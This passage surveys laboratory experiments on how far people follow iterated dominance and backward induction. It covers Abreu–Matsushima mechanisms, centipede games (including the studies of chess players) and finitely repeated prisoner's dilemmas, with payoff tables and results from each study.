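Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the simultaneous mechanism on 90 people in three sessions, with 4, 8 or 12 pieces. Over the whole game, matching on red was worth 480 and matching on blue 240, and the fine was 90. Each person played one practice round and 14 paid rounds, always with a new opponent. In theory, the fine forces an all-blue result with 8 or 12 pieces but not with 4.

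The results were almost the reverse. In the last seven rounds with 8 and 12 pieces, only one list in thirty was all blue. With four pieces, 29 of the 30 lists were all blue by the final round. In all three sessions, people typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red.

Sefton and Yavaş interpret this as about four rounds of iterated dominance. Accepting that number is risky, however, because starting with red isn't dominated in the four-piece session, where a match on red is worth 120, more than the fine of 90. Some people may have started with blue just to avoid the fine.

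Stopping early was also a sensible response to the other people in the room. Suppose a player with 12 pieces expects the opponent to choose four blues and then eight reds:

| Player's own list | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 12 blues | 4 × 20 = 80 |
| 4 blues, then 8 reds | 4 × 20 + 8 × 40 − 90 = 310 |
| 5 blues, then 7 reds | 4 × 20 + 7 × 40 = 360 |

Even a player who fully understood the argument would have lost money by following it. The best reply was to choose blue just once more than the opponent.

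In a second experiment with 90 other people, both players did better by matching on blue, but red was the safer choice. With twelve pieces, 38% of lists were all blue, a much larger share than in the first experiment. With four pieces, the share was 43%, which was smaller than in the first experiment. With eight pieces, all-blue lists fell from 11 of 30 in the first round to none in the last.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the two mechanisms directly, using the ten-piece game with a fine of 50. They ran five sessions of each mechanism, with 16 or 18 students per session. Each student played 17 rounds, the first three for practice, and almost always faced a new opponent.

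| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| All-blue games, first paid round | 0 of 43 | 3 of 44 |
| All-blue games, final round | 30% | 18% |
| All-blue games, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Range across sessions | 0% to 37% | 0% to 31% |
| Undominated strategies | 95% | 98% (second movers) |

People nearly always took the first step of the argument but rarely completed it. They did no better with the sequential version, although it shows players where to start. If anything, they did slightly worse, but most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

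People moved towards the prediction with practice. They began with three or four blues on average and chose mostly blue by the final round. They may have learned to reason further, but Katok and colleagues point out that they may simply have adjusted towards better replies to earlier opponents. In the simultaneous version, where the best reply is one more blue than the opponent chose, such adjustments lead step by step to the all-blue result.

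Other experiments find that people apply only a few steps of dominance. In the evidence summarised in Wang's (2025) course slides, *Dominance-Solvable Games*, nearly everyone uses at least one step and the median is two, though Wang marks the median as possibly oversimplified.

People may stop early because they doubt that others will reason correctly. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a different sequential mechanism, designed to make buyers report a good's value truthfully. Many buyers lied because they expected the seller to respond irrationally. Lying became more common and persistent when the experimenters made the good's value slightly uncertain.

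### Centipede games in the laboratory

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment in 1992. In their basic four-decision version, the first player could stop at once and take $0.40, leaving $0.10 for the other player. Each time a player continued, both amounts doubled and the larger one switched to the other player. Of 662 games in all their versions, only 37 ended at the first decision, and in 23 nobody stopped. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) calls such behaviour "grossly inconsistent" with subgame perfection.

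The first player risks little by continuing in this game. If the second player stops at the next decision, the first player gets $0.20 instead of $0.40, but if the second player continues, the first can take $1.60. The first player therefore gains on average by continuing if the second continues with probability above 1/7. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by assuming a small chance that the opponent is an altruist who always continues. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even selfish players then have a reason to continue for a while.

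Two studies of chess players, who are used to thinking ahead, reached opposite results. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that 69% of chess players stopped the centipede game at once, as did every grandmaster. In *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players almost never did, but many of the same players could solve Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding to a running total and the one who reaches 100 wins. A player in a winning position in Race to 100 can force a win whatever the opponent does, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. Players' performance in that game was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game, so continuing is not good evidence that somebody can't reason backward.

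Some people may also care about more than their own payoff. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) links continuing in a centipede game to the chance of a fair result. Participants had to leave if they failed questions about the rules five times, so the rest are unlikely to have continued the game simply because they misunderstood the payoffs.

How people enter their choices may also matter. Most experimenters let players decide as the game unfolds, but Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang (1998) had each player choose a stopping point in advance. Standard theory treats the two methods as equivalent, but several behavioural theories predict that people will play differently under each.

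### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four and eight periods. They varied how tempting it was to defect and had people play the whole game many times. Backward induction predicts defection from the start in every version, but early cooperation depended strongly on the payoffs and the number of periods.

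With experience, people settled on cooperating until a certain period, as long as the other player did, and defecting after that. Among pairs who cooperated, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience. Backward induction predicts a shift in this direction, but the shift can happen without anyone working through the whole argument. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the best reply to someone who plans to defect from period 8 is to defect from period 7. If others then learn to defect from period 7, the best reply is to defect from period 6.

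Embrey and colleagues also estimated a learning model for each participant and used the models to simulate play with much more experience. The simulations suggest that cooperation can unravel very slowly, especially in games where cooperation is worth more at the start.
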